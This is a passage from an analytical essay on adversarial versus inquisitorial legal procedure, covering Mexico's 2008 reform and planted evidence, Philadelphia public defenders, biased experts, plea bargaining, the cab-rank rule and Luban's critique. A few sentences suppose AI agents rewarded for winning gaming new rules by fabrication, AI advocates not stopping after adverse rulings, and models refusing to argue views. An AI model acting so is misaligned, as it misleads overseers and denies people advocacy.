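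The results for pairs are less reliable than those for individual students. Some students had no real opponent, so the researchers matched them afterwards, with only five to ten pairs for each combination. Nobody could respond to the other side's evidence. The experiment measured what a judge would see, which matters for accuracy, but not whether the judge would decide correctly.

Block, Parker and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, tested more directly whether a hidden fact comes out. Inquisitorial questioning revealed a damaging fact more often when only one party knew it, but adversarial procedure did better when the opponent had a clue to it. This fits the earlier example of the damaged crates, where the tenant could not help the judge if the shopkeeper kept the crates in a locked storeroom.

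### Fairness and accuracy

Thibaut and Walker's *Procedural Justice* (1975) brought together experiments on how fair people find the two procedures. Participants generally rated adversarial procedure as fairer, even when they lost. Thibaut and Walker thought that people value control over how their own case is presented. In *Procedure*, from the same line of research, LaTour, Houlden and colleagues argue that a democracy cannot identify acceptable procedures without considering how participants perceive them.

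A procedure can seem fair without being accurate, and people may be aware of this. In *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff*, Sevier (2014) asked about truth and justice separately, and people tended to see inquisitorial procedure as better at finding the truth and adversarial procedure as better at delivering justice. These experiments therefore suggest that people accept adversarial procedure more readily, but they give no reason to think it is more accurate.

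Even the evidence on acceptance has an exception. When Lind and colleagues asked their law students how fairly the other lawyer had behaved, partisan students rated a partisan opponent as less fair than a neutral one only when the facts were against their own side. These students were the most likely to lose, and an institution most needs the losers to accept its decisions. This doesn't contradict Thibaut and Walker, because the students were rating an opponent's conduct rather than the whole procedure. A student who loses a mock case also gives up very little, whereas someone who loses an argument about abortion or animal farming may have to live with what they consider a serious wrong.

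### Mexico before and after 2008

Mexico's old procedure was inquisitorial, but it had no real neutral arbiter. Magaloni and Salmón explain in *Fabricated justice* (2026) that the prosecutor led the inquiry, certified the evidence and often presided over hearings while a court secretary transcribed them. The judge did not have to attend and could rule on the written file. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that signs of physical abuse did not invalidate a confession if other evidence in the file supported it. Under these rules, the police could have beaten a confession out of the neighbour before he saw a lawyer, and a judge who had never met him could have used it to convict him.

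Mexico's Congress approved a reform in 2008 that introduced oral trials, at which the two sides present their evidence in front of a judge. A separate "control judge" checks soon after an arrest whether the detention was lawful, releases the suspect if it was not, and excludes evidence that the police obtained illegally. Courts can use a confession only if the suspect made it with a defence lawyer present. The police must take suspects to the prosecutor without interrogating them first.

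Officials had to rewrite legal codes, refit courtrooms and retrain judges, lawyers and police, which was too much to do everywhere at once. States introduced the new procedure on their own timetables, many of them one judicial district at a time. Magaloni and Rodriguez (2020), in *Institutionalized Police Brutality*, counted 65 start dates between 2014 and June 2016.

These dates help separate the reform's effect from the effects of other changes in Mexico. In an invented example, the share of prisoners reporting torture falls from 60% to 48% in a district that adopted the reform, and from 60% to 53% over the same period in a district that had not yet adopted it. Torture would have fallen by 7 points anyway, so only the other 5 points of the 12-point fall count as the reform's effect. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, works only if torture would have followed the same trend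 in both districts without the reform.

### Less torture

Magaloni and Rodriguez applied this method to a 2016 government survey of 58,127 prisoners. Their torture category covered suffocation, submersion in water, electric shocks, burning, stabbing and crushing with heavy objects. Beatings and threats were separate categories. Across the whole sample, 54% of prisoners reported torture, and people accused of theft reported it about as often as people accused of homicide.

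The table compares prisoners arrested before and after the reform in the states that introduced it area by area. The last column gives the range of Magaloni and Rodriguez's estimates, which also adjust for the year and place of arrest and for prisoners' age, sex, education, income and indigenous language.

| Abuse | Before the reform | After the reform | Simple difference | Estimated effect of the reform |
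|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture | 56.3% | 37.5% | −18.8 points | −3.9 to −5.9 points |
| Beatings | 67.6% | 47.7% | −19.9 points | −5.6 to −8.0 points |
| Threats | 65.0% | 47.7% | −17.4 points | −5.5 to −7.1 points |

Something other than the reform therefore explains most of the simple difference. Abuse had already begun to fall around 2012, at the end of a presidency that had sent soldiers to fight the drug gangs. The policy brief *Fabricated Justice* (Fuentes and Juárez, 2026) presents the simple differences as the causal effect of the reform, which makes the effect look about three times as large as it was.

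The smaller estimates hold up fairly well. When Magaloni and Rodriguez tested false start dates two, three or four years before the reform, they found no significant effect, as expected if the real start date mattered. They also considered whether torture fell only because the police had begun to arrest different people. Arrests for theft fell after the reform, but after accounting for this, they still found a reduction in torture of about 4 points.

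The survey covers only people in prison, so it would miss any suspects whom control judges freed because the police had tortured them. Reported torture would then fall even if the police tortured just as many people as before. Later interviews with police officers and prosecutors suggest that their behaviour did change, but these releases could still explain some of the measured fall.

The reform also did little for people accused of organised crime. The law lets the authorities hold such suspects for up to 40 days without charge, and then for another 40. Magaloni and Rodriguez found that the reform reduced torture by almost 6 points for other prisoners but only about half a point for this group, which they defined broadly enough to include everyone accused of homicide. Joint operations by soldiers and police had raised torture by 5 to 10 points, about as much as the reform later reduced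 it.

### More planted evidence

Using a second survey, of roughly 60,000 prisoners in 2021, Magaloni and Salmón estimated that the reform had reduced reports of torture by 8.5 percentage points, from 58% to about 50%. This estimate needs some caution because torture may already have been falling faster in the reforming districts before the reform arrived. When they tested a false start date two years before the real one, they still found a fall of 4 points. They write that none of the false dates gave a significant result, but they mark this one as significant in their table.

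Over the same period, prosecutors relied more on physical evidence. Before the reform, 17% of convicted prisoners said that the evidence against them included drugs or weapons, and the reform raised this by about 3 percentage points. The share of convicted prisoners serving sentences for drug trafficking rose by 2 percentage points. One passage in the paper describes this as a fall, but the results table and a further analysis both show a rise. *Mexico’s Rule of Law Reforms, Declines in Torture*, a summary by Stanford's CDDRL, also lists a decline in homicide convictions. The share of homicide convictions did fall over time, but Magaloni and Salmón found no evidence that the reform caused this.

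These numbers don't show that anyone planted the drugs. An honest police force that can no longer beat people into confessing ought to rely more on physical evidence, which would produce the same 3-point rise. The case for fabrication comes from fieldwork. One of the researchers spent 18 months in Mexico City's prosecution service between 2019 and 2022, reading 116 files and watching 32 suspects being booked. The other had spoken to 115 police officers in Mexico City, Guadalajara and Monterrey.

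Their observations are hard to explain innocently. Officers brought in a bag of marijuana with "POLICÍA $125" written on it, apparently by the dealer who had sold it to them. The prosecutor gave them hand sanitizer to wipe off the writing before the forensic team photographed it. At another office, the same woman appeared as the victim in several robberies under different names. The police often produced the same cheap brand of serrated knife as the robber's weapon. When judges became more lenient about drug dealing, one office switched to inventing robberies. An officer said that they used to pressure the person and now pressure the paperwork.

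The fieldwork shows that fabrication was routine in the Mexico City offices the researcher visited, but not how much the reform increased it, because nobody had made the same observations there before the reform. Magaloni and Salmón's main estimates exclude Mexico City because it introduced the reform by type of crime. A prosecutor who complained about the practice said that there had always been fake arrests, though never so many.

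Mexico's experience bears on the premise that courts work because of their structure rather than the virtue of the people in them. Magaloni and Rodriguez contrast these two explanations of police brutality, and their results favour structure. Torture fell when the rules changed, without anyone replacing the police with kinder people. But the pressure for convictions remained. Monthly evaluations rewarded prosecutors for more indictments and fewer rejected arrests, and one said that her superiors had demoted her for refusing fabricated evidence. Officials had little ability to investigate crimes honestly, so they found another way to produce the results their superiors wanted. An AI agent whose developers reward it for winning could respond to a new rule the same way.

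A defence lawyer should be the one to expose planted evidence. In the American drug cases described earlier, lawyers who attacked the word of a single officer pushed the police into collecting better evidence. Mexican defence lawyers also knew about the planting, and one explained to the researchers the slang for different kinds of it. But if an officer says that he saw a drug sale and the buyer ran away, the defence may have no witness who can contradict him. In arguing for opposed parties, Milgrom and Roberts assumed that neither could fake evidence, but the Mexican police could do so with something as cheap as a kitchen knife.

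### Rival advocates or a supervising judge

The Mexican estimates measure the whole package of reforms, so they don't show how much the rival advocates contributed. Other evidence suggests that the judge and the limits on confessions did more. Magaloni and Salmón estimate that, after the reform, the share of prisoners who said a judge had attended their trial rose by 33 points, from 41%, while the presence of defence lawyers rose by 13 points, from 58%. The judge's role changed much more than the defence lawyer's, although attendance alone doesn't prove influence.

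The pattern of abuse supports the same conclusion. Magaloni and Rodriguez found that torture fell most clearly, by about 10 points, in arrests by the ministerial police, who work for the prosecutors, and almost didn't change in arrests by municipal police. They note that officials are most likely to force a confession at the prosecutors' stage, long before two lawyers argue at a trial. Police officers told the researchers that they had changed their behaviour because they expected judges to release suspects whose rights the police had violated. Officers also said that the bonuses some forces had paid for each arrest no longer made sense.

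Mexican courts had also begun to take torture more seriously before most trials became adversarial. Magaloni and Rodriguez used a computer model to sort 2,078 statements of the Supreme Court's criminal law doctrine by topic, and found that the share about human rights and torture rose steadily from around 2008. In 2013, before the new national code existed, the Supreme Court freed twelve people whom lower courts had convicted of a massacre, because the prosecution had relied on forged evidence and coerced testimony. Most of Europe had abolished judicial torture by 1850, and in many of those countries officials still lead investigations. Courts can evidently stop accepting confessions made under torture without having rival advocates at trial.

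Between 2005 and 2008, Colombia introduced a new code in stages that made judges, instead of prosecutors, responsible for authorising arrests. Fuentes and Juárez cite Kronick, Idrobo and Slough (2024), who found that arrests fell by 40–60% within months. Arrests for vandalism fell by 90%, while arrests for homicide stayed about the same. The police seem to have stopped making arrests they could not justify to a judge. But the code was also part of a wider move to adversarial procedure, so even this case doesn't completely isolate the judge's effect. Stricter judges also don't always make people safer. In Venezuela, researchers found that similar reforms led the police to kill more suspects instead of taking them to court.

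Defence lawyers still mattered in Mexico, though partly for a different reason than the adversarial argument gives. A confession now counts only if a lawyer was present, and it is harder to torture someone in front of a person whose job is to protect him. This protection comes from the lawyer's loyalty to the suspect rather than from a contest between two cases, so a country could adopt the same rule and keep a judge-led inquiry. Mexico therefore gives good evidence that outside checks can restrain officials, but much weaker evidence that two partisans do better than one neutral arbiter, because the old system never really had a neutral arbiter.

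### Elected judges

In June 2025, Mexicans elected judges for the first time under a constitutional reform, including every Supreme Court justice. The prisoner surveys date from 2016 and 2021, so their results describe a system in which judges were not elected.

This could weaken the check that probably did most to reduce torture. A control judge protects suspects by releasing people whom much of the public believes are guilty. At a neighbourhood meeting that Magaloni and Salmón attended, residents complained about a man who robbed people near a subway station, and the police captain suggested that judges might have let him go. Prosecutors already responded to such anger by pursuing cases they knew were false. A judge who wants to win an election may hesitate to throw out a confession or release an unpopular suspect, even when the law still requires it.

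Elections might not have this effect. Magaloni and Rodriguez point out that voters in a democracy also have reason to fear abusive police, but suspect that fear of crime may be stronger. A new prisoner survey could help settle the matter. The elections changed how judges are chosen, but prosecutors and defence lawyers still argue opposite sides. If torture rose again only where voters had replaced the judges, that would be further evidence that the earlier fall depended more on the judges than on the advocates.

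## How partisanship distorts verdicts, and the rules that correct it

Opposing lawyers can bring out facts that a judge working alone would miss. But a lawyer can also win because she has more money, her expert witness favors her side, or she hid a damaging document. Courts have rules against these things, and some rules work much better than others. If good verdicts depend on those rules, anyone who copies only the opposing advocates will not get the same results.

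### Unequal lawyers

Most of the economists' models described earlier give the two sides similar abilities. Real lawyers differ, but their results are hard to compare because good lawyers may attract easier cases. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, avoided this problem by studying a rule that Philadelphia had used since 1993. About 95% of the city's murder defendants could not afford a lawyer. A clerk logged these defendants and assigned every fifth one to the Defender Association, a nonprofit with salaried public defenders. Judges chose private lawyers for the other four. A defendant's place in the log was unrelated to his guilt, so the two groups should have had similar cases. Their ages, neighbourhoods and criminal records were indeed much alike.

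Many defendants later changed lawyers, often because the public defenders had once represented a witness in the case. At the formal arraignment, only 59.2% of defendants assigned a public defender still had one, while 15.5% of those assigned a private lawyer now had a public defender. Anderson and Heaton therefore compared defendants by their original assignment and scaled up the difference to account for the switching. For example, 26.2% of those assigned a private lawyer received life sentences, against 19.5% of those assigned a public defender, a gap of 6.7 points. Because the assignment changed the type of lawyer for only about 44 in every 100 defendants, this gap implies that being represented by a public defender lowered the chance of a life sentence by about 15 points.

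The table shows their preferred estimates, which also adjust for the defendants' records and charges.

| Outcome | Average for defendants assigned a private lawyer | Estimated effect of having a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | −3.7 points (could be chance) |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | −11.0 points |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | −16.1 points |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | −2.6 years |
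| Pleaded guilty to at least some charges | 28.1% | +21.3 points |

The murder result has the weakest support of the large effects. It is about half as large without the adjustments, and it loses significance after a correction for testing many outcomes. The life-sentence result remains significant after that correction. It also appears among people charged together in the same case, who faced the same police work and largely the same witnesses.

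Nobody has an independent record of who was guilty, so we can't tell whether the public defenders corrected harsh sentences or won undeserved leniency. But two groups with similar cases should receive similar sentences on average. These groups did not, so the sentences in at least one of them must have been wrong on average.

The usual remedy for unequal advocates is to pay for a lawyer when the defendant can't. Every defendant in this comparison had such a lawyer, but the city chose and paid the private lawyers differently from the public defenders. A private lawyer got a flat $1,333 for preparing a case that ended before trial, or $2,000 if it went to trial, and then up to $400 for each further day in court. He or she earned nothing more for spending another week looking for witnesses. The judges who appointed these lawyers had crowded dockets, and the courts' own budget covered defence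 lawyers. Some interviewees told Anderson and Heaton that a lawyer who wanted more appointments had reason not to ask for many experts or take up much time. The public defenders worked in pairs, with their own investigators and some money for experts, and did not need a judge's favour to get the next case.

These explanations rest on twenty interviews, and Anderson worked for a unit of the Defender Association until 2004. His former job is a reason for some caution about the interviews, but it could not have influenced the clerk's log.

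In 2012 the court raised the fee for a lead lawyer in a death-penalty case to a flat $10,000, whether or not the case went to trial. Lawyers no longer earned more by going to trial, but they still earned nothing extra for preparation, and the old fees remained in other murder cases. *Philadelphia defendants with court-appointed lawyers fare worse in murder trials, study says* (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2011) quotes Marc Bookman, a campaigner for better defence in capital cases, who also wanted more lawyers to take such cases and a limit on each lawyer's caseload. That seems right, since a lawyer with sixty cases can't prepare them all, even with better pay.

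### Experts who lean towards their side

Lawyers are openly partisan, but expert witnesses are supposed to give the same opinion whichever side hires them. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) tested whether they do. The researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders on two standard measures of risk.

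Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes how the researchers deceived the experts. The researchers offered them free training, then asked them to score files for what was said to be a large case about the long-term detention of sex offenders. A retired lawyer spent 15 minutes with them, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. Only four participants guessed that the case was fake.

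The prosecution's experts scored the offenders about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a 40-point scale on which 30 is the usual threshold for danger. The researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution's expert gave a score more than six points higher, which ordinary scoring error should produce in less than 3% of pairs. The gap was smaller on the other measure, the more standardised Static-99. Even after the researchers sent participants their scores, the participants still tended to think that other kinds of expert were the biased ones.

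The experts were randomly assigned to sides, so the lawyers could not have caused the gap by picking sympathetic ones. In real cases lawyers can choose their experts, which may widen the gap. *When experts disagreed, who was correct?* (Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2012) describes earlier research on actual detention cases, in which the state's experts reported much higher scores than the defence's.

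Experts also choose which side to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whose requests they would accept in death-penalty cases. Most (140) would work for either side or the court. Eighteen, who as a group strongly opposed the death penalty, would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and nobody would do the reverse. The 42 who refused all such work also opposed the death penalty more than the 140 who would work for anyone. So even a court that hires its own expert chooses from a group that supports the death penalty a little more than the profession as a whole.

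American federal judges can appoint an expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993) reports that 87% of the judges who answered a survey thought such experts could help in certain cases, but only 20% had ever appointed one, and about half of those had done so just once. The judges regarded an appointment as an extraordinary step, for cases in which the parties had failed to explain the facts adequately. They often recognised the need only on the eve of trial, and paying the expert was difficult when one party was poor.

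When judges did appoint an expert, the expert's report or testimony strongly influenced the outcome. This is useful if the expert is right, but a mistaken expert creates the same problem as a mistaken neutral judge. Rule 706 guards against this by letting both parties question the appointed expert, and some judges chose it over other powers for that reason. However, judges often found experts through personal and professional contacts. They also often talked to the experts without the parties present, usually with the parties' consent, which left the parties unable to challenge what the experts said in those conversations.

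There is also little direct evidence that experts hired by a court are less biased. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to assess an ambiguous allegation of child sexual abuse. Each was told that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them. Those working for the defence put more weight on evidence against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer, though the groups' overall ratings of credibility did not differ significantly. The court's experts did not differ significantly from either side, so the experiment can't show that they were more neutral. Each party's letter to its experts also stressed that party's arguments, while the court's letter mentioned both sides' arguments, so it is hard to separate the effect of loyalty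 from the effect of what participants had just read.

Half of the participants used a structured method in which they listed the evidence and marked how well each item fitted three rival explanations. The method did not significantly change the bias. Telling a hired expert to consider the other side therefore looks like a poor substitute for letting someone else question him.

Judges can also exclude unreliable expert evidence altogether. But according to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a federal judge need not make findings about the reliability of an expert's opinion if nobody objects to it. The defendant who most needs this protection may have a lawyer who lacks the knowledge or time to object.

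### What lawyers may keep quiet

Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge, thought the trouble went much deeper than bad experts. In his lecture *The Search for Truth* (1975), he argued that the adversary system ranks truth too low among the purposes of courts. He later repeated the complaint in *Some Comments on Our Constitutionalized Adversary System by Monroe H. Freedman*, a reply to Freedman in which he recalled the "obfuscation and downright perjury" he had watched from the bench. Frankel was well placed to see such conduct, but one judge's experience doesn't establish how common it was.

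Lawyers can mislead a court without anyone committing perjury. Suppose the neighbour in the robbery case has privately told his lawyer that he did it. The shopkeeper identified him correctly, but she was not wearing her glasses. His lawyer can ask her how far she sees without them, and then tell the jury that the prosecution has not proved its case. The questions are fair and her answers are true, but they may lead the jury to doubt an accurate witness.

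The duty of candour, which forbids a lawyer to mislead the judge, does not stop partisanship from distorting verdicts. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3, a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement to the court or offer evidence that she knows is false. If she learns that her client has lied on the stand, she must put it right, even if that means revealing something he told her in confidence. She must also tell the judge about a binding legal decision that hurts her side if her opponent has missed it. But she doesn't generally have to volunteer harmful facts, and because the rule depends on what she knows, she has a reason not to ask her client too many questions.

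The same rule lets lawyers keep quiet about unfavorable facts only when an opponent is present who could raise them. When only one side is present, as in an application for an emergency order, the lawyer must tell the judge every material fact she knows, including those that hurt her client.

Opponents can do this only if they can get at the facts. In American civil cases, disclosure lets each side demand documents and question witnesses under oath before the trial. The shopkeeper whose ceiling leaked could ask for the tenant's plumbing bills, for example. In criminal cases, the prosecutor usually decides which evidence is material and so has to go to the defence. If she wrongly withholds the report of a stranger's fingerprint, the defence may never learn that the report exists. Disclosure works best when the other side already has some idea of what evidence there is.

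Frankel wanted lawyers to go further, by reporting important evidence that they did not intend to use and correcting misleading testimony, unless a legal privilege applied. Freedman objected that clients would stop confiding in their lawyers. A guilty client might tell his lawyer nothing, and an innocent one might hide a fact that he wrongly believed would ruin him. If the neighbour hid that he was in the shop that afternoon, his lawyer could not explain his fingerprints on the counter. Freedman's objection is somewhat like Xu and Suen's finding that a party who must reveal everything may not investigate at all.

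A confidentiality rule could, however, protect what a client tells his lawyer and still require her to hand over the plumbing bill, which existed before he spoke to her. American civil disclosure already works roughly this way. Freedman's objection is strongest for a client's own words and in criminal cases, where a defendant has a right not to help convict himself, but it is much weaker for a company's files.

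### Spending to win

Disclosure can make lawsuits expensive because someone has to collect and read the documents. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in *Trials on Trial* (1980) that adversarial procedure wastes money for a more basic reason, which is that in most disputes the side in the wrong pays to mislead the court and the other side then has to pay to undo the effect.

A simple version of the kind of contest Tullock studied shows how the waste arises. Suppose $100,000 is at stake, the evidence is evenly balanced, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If each side has spent *s* dollars, one more dollar raises a side's chance of winning by about 1/(4*s*), which is worth $100,000/(4*s*). Each side keeps spending until that value falls to $1, which happens at $25,000. Together they spend half the amount in dispute on lawyers, but each has the same even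 chance it would have had if both had spent half as much.

The example assumes that all the spending goes to persuasion. Some of it pays for an inspection of the pipes, which the judge would want done, so less is wasted than the example implies. But it still shows why neither party can safely cut its budget alone.

In an ordinary American lawsuit each side pays its own costs, while in England and Germany the loser generally pays at least part of the winner's. In this example, the loser-pays rule increases spending. If the loser pays both bills in full, an extra dollar costs a party only 50 cents on average, because it has an even chance of getting the dollar back. By improving the party's chance of winning, the extra dollar also brings in an expected 50 cents plus $25,000/*s*, since winning now saves the party both bills as well. That is always more than 50 cents, so each side always has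 a reason to spend more.

German law limits the problem by capping what the winner can recover according to a fee schedule tied to the amount in dispute. If each party in the example could recover at most $10,000, the difference between winning and losing would be $120,000 and each would spend $30,000, which is still more than under the American rule. The main benefit of making losers pay is that people can afford to bring good small claims. A shopkeeper who would have to spend $6,000 to recover $5,000 won't sue unless she expects to recover most of her costs. But the same rule may deter a poor claimant with a good but uncertain case.

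### Convictions without a trial

In criminal cases, the two sides often avoid the cost of a trial by agreeing on the result. In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the US Supreme Court reported that 97% of federal convictions and 94% of state convictions came from guilty pleas. Not all of these pleas followed a bargain, but the court treated bargaining as central to American criminal justice.

A plea bargain can make it sensible for an innocent person to plead guilty. Suppose the neighbour would get ten years if a jury convicted him, and his lawyer puts the chance of that at 30%. His expected sentence at trial is then three years. If the prosecutor offers one year, he may accept, whether or not he robbed the shop. The weaker the prosecution's case, the better the offer has to be, so bargaining can prevent a trial in the cases where one would be most useful.

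Before accepting a guilty plea, a federal judge must question the defendant in person, make sure that nobody has forced him to plead, and find a factual basis for the charge. She can reject the agreement, but her main sources of information are two lawyers who both want her to approve it. Milgrom and Roberts's argument for opposed parties depends on the parties wanting opposite things, and once they have made a deal, they no longer do. The neighbour himself has to confirm the story to get his one year. Prosecutors also have to disclose less at this stage. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the constitution does not require them, before a guilty plea, to reveal material that could discredit their witnesses.

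Germany's rule that judges must still establish the truth after an agreed confession has not worked well either. In 2013 the country's Constitutional Court upheld the law on these agreements but found that criminal courts were disregarding it to a considerable extent. A court that bargained to save time has little reason to carry out the full inquiry afterwards.

More guilty pleas don't always mean worse defence, though. In Philadelphia, public defenders' clients pleaded guilty much more often than other defendants and still spent less time in prison. Anderson and Heaton suggest that the public defenders persuaded clients to admit lesser charges, while the private lawyers' clients more often went to trial and lost. Interviewees said the public defenders spent far more time with clients and earned their trust. One private lawyer thought time with clients was overrated, and generally accepted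 a client's wish to go to trial. So to get a good bargain, lawyers seem to need to prepare well enough to know what would happen at trial.

### Langbein's German alternative

Langbein, whose criticism of plea bargaining came up earlier, also argued in 1985 for Germany's way of handling civil disputes. He wanted to keep partisan lawyers but have the judge do most of the fact-finding. In a German civil case, the lawyers set out each side's claims and name the witnesses and documents that support them. The judge then decides which evidence to hear and in what order, and questions the witnesses first. The lawyers can add questions, comment on the evidence, and argue about the law as fiercely as American lawyers do.

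In the leak case, the judge might begin by appointing a plumber to look at the tenant's pipes. If the pipes are sound, the shopkeeper loses and the court doesn't need to count the crates. An American court would normally hear everything at a single trial, so both sides would have to prepare for the crates, the pipes and any surprise from the other side. A German court can arrange another hearing if something new turns up. Langbein thought this option removed much of the reason for America's long and costly preparation.

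His proposal also deals with two of the distortions described above. German lawyers do not usually rehearse witnesses, so a witness is less likely to absorb a lawyer's version of events, as the student witnesses did after talking to partisan lawyers. The court normally chooses the expert after hearing from the parties. The parties can criticise his report, ask him to explain it, and hire their own experts to attack it.

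Samuel Gross, an American law professor, accepted that the German system was more efficient, but Langbein did not persuade him that it was also more accurate. Gross also argued that inefficiency has some value, because expensive lawsuits give people a reason to settle their quarrels or drop them. That is true, but high costs discourage a shopkeeper with a good claim for $5,000 as much as one with a bad claim, and a rich opponent can raise those costs on purpose.

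Ronald Allen and three co-authors questioned most of Langbein's account of what German judges do and asked for more detail and fewer generalisations. Langbein defended his account, and neither side persuaded the other. Part of the difficulty is that German civil judges control the facts less than the word "inquisitorial" suggests. The parties decide what to claim and what to dispute, and the judge, unlike a German criminal judge, generally accepts any fact they agree on.

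Nobody in the dispute measured which country's civil courts get the facts right more often, so Gross's doubt about accuracy remains unresolved. Langbein's judge may also have the weakness that worried Fuller and Randall. She can choose to begin with the pipes only if she already has a theory about what matters, and a mistaken theory could lead her to end the case before she hears the evidence against it. The lawyers can object and the loser can appeal, but a 2002 reform limited how far German appeal courts can reopen the facts.

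Still, Langbein's example makes it harder to credit partisan control of the evidence for accurate verdicts. German civil lawyers contest almost everything, but they don't coach the witnesses or choose the main expert. If German verdicts are about as accurate as American ones, and nobody has shown that they aren't, then the useful part of advocacy is challenging the other side's case and the judge's theory.

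### The rules that advocacy depends on

Most of the corrective rules work only if a capable opponent uses them. A judge may never examine an expert's methods unless somebody objects, and a company doesn't hand over a document that nobody has requested. The first requirements are therefore equal funding and a way of choosing advocates that doesn't make them dependent on the judge. The Philadelphia defendants all had the same legal rights, but their sentences differed depending on who represented them.

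Disclosure and the ban on false evidence matter nearly as much, because even a well-funded opponent can't answer evidence that he never sees or cannot show to be fake. The Mexican defence lawyers knew that the police planted knives but could not prove it. These rules also need penalties. A lawyer who lies to a court can lose her licence and her living, which makes lying costly, as the more encouraging economic models require.

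Even two well-funded and honest advocates can't help a judge when they want the same result or when both have hired experts biased toward their side. The judge then needs the power to appoint her own expert or reject the parties' bargain, and enough time and independence to use it. American judges have both powers but seldom appoint experts. Rules on legal costs do less to improve the accuracy of any one verdict, but they affect how many people can get one.

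None of these rules requires a lawyer to believe in her client's case. The neighbour's lawyer can follow them all, cross-examine the shopkeeper about her glasses, and help a man she knows is guilty go free. The rules of procedure do not settle the moral question of whether she acts wrongly.

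## Advocates by role and advocates by conviction

A lawyer who knows that his client is guilty may still use a truthful shopkeeper's missing glasses to cast doubt on her evidence. Most people would think badly of someone who did the same to her over dinner, leading the other guests to doubt her. Lawyers usually defend themselves by appealing to role morality, the idea that a social role can permit or even require acts that would otherwise be wrong. On this view, it is the jury's job, not the lawyer's, to decide whether the client is guilty.

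Courts need lawyers to be detached in two ways. Lawyers must be willing to argue for causes they don't believe in, and they must stop when a court rules against causes they do believe in. AI agents that argue ethical views would serve people who believe in their causes, and some agents might have views of their own. Such conviction removes the need for the first kind of detachment, but it makes it harder to stop after an adverse ruling.

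### Taking cases regardless of belief

In England and Wales, barristers, who specialise in arguing in court, often have a duty to represent people they disagree with. This is called the cab-rank rule, after the taxi driver who must take the next passenger in the queue. The rule, reproduced in the Legal Services Board's *Annex A Reflections on the cab rank rules* (2023), requires a self-employed barrister to accept a case from a solicitor if it suits her experience and field, whatever she thinks of the client's character, cause or guilt. She can still refuse for practical reasons, for instance if the fee is too low or she would have to cancel another commitment.

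Thomas Erskine gave the classic defence of this duty in 1792, when he represented Thomas Paine on a charge of seditious libel. He argued that an advocate who turns a defendant away because he thinks badly of the case makes himself the judge before the trial has begun. *In Defense of Lawyers Playing Their Part*, a forum post, similarly argues that if lawyers defended only people they would vouch for, their individual impressions would replace the decision of a jury that had heard both sides and is likely to be right more often.

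Some barristers reject the cab-rank rule on grounds of conscience. Legal Futures' *Lawyers’ eco-declaration sparks cab-rank rule row* reports that in March 2023 more than 120 lawyers signed a declaration that they would not act for new fossil fuel projects or prosecute climate protesters. Only 18 of them were barristers, according to *Is it time to re-assess the cab rank rule?* (O'Connor, 2023). Vineall, the chair of the barristers' professional body, replied in *A statement from Nick Vineall KC Chair of the Bar Council* that the rule lets people get the lawyer of their choice even if a lobby dislikes them.

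The rule may do less than its defenders claim. The regulator took no action over the declaration, and Legal Futures' *“Relatively straightforward” for barristers to avoid cab-rank rule* reports that the Legal Services Board, which oversees legal regulators, thought barristers could easily rely on the exemptions. An oil company refused by eighteen barristers also still has plenty of choice in a profession of roughly 17,000. Refusals could matter more with AI, because a few developers supply most of the leading models. If one of them decided that its models would not argue a certain ethical view, everyone who relied on those models would lose an advocate for it.

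### Luban's criticism of the "adversary system excuse"

*The Rule of Law in Action* (Spaulding, 2008) recounts how Samuel Williston, an American authority on contract law, defended a client in a financial dispute. The other side never asked about certain letters, and the judge ruled for Williston's client partly because of a supposed fact that Williston knew was untrue. Williston had the letter that disproved it in front of him but said nothing. He later wrote that he had no doubt he had behaved properly, though he had felt "somewhat uncomfortable".

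The philosopher David Luban has spent much of his career criticising this kind of defence. The argument of Luban (2007), in *The adversary system excuse*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Advocacy sometimes requires acts that ordinary morality condemns, so it needs a special justification.
2. Lawyers justify these acts by pointing to the system. Williston kept quiet out of loyalty, his role required loyalty, the adversary system needs people in that role, and the system serves justice. His excuse is therefore only as good as the case for the system.
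3. The system's results don't provide a strong case. Lawyers obscure the truth, press for more than their clients are entitled to, and don't reliably balance each other.
4. The system isn't valuable enough in itself either. Serving one client's autonomy can damage someone else's. The public has accepted the system without really consenting to it, and it has changed too much over time for tradition to justify it.
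5. That leaves a pragmatic defence, which is that the system does about as well as the alternatives and would be difficult to replace.
6. A pragmatic defence is a good enough reason to keep an institution, but it can't excuse serious wrongs that people commit within it.

Luban concludes that lawyers should normally follow their professional duties but disobey them when a serious moral obligation points the other way.

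The evidence in earlier sections fits his third premise fairly well, since neither the economic models nor the experiments show that partisans generally produce more accurate decisions. But he makes an exception for criminal defence, where the lawyer protects an individual against the state. The neighbour's lawyer therefore has a better excuse than Williston, who protected one private party's money from another private party.

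The last premise is more open to dispute. Driving on the left has only a pragmatic justification, yet a driver who ignores the convention can do serious wrong, so a pragmatic rule can create serious duties. But it is less clear that such a rule can excuse serious harm. A driver who sees a child on the road can't excuse hitting her by saying he was in the correct lane.

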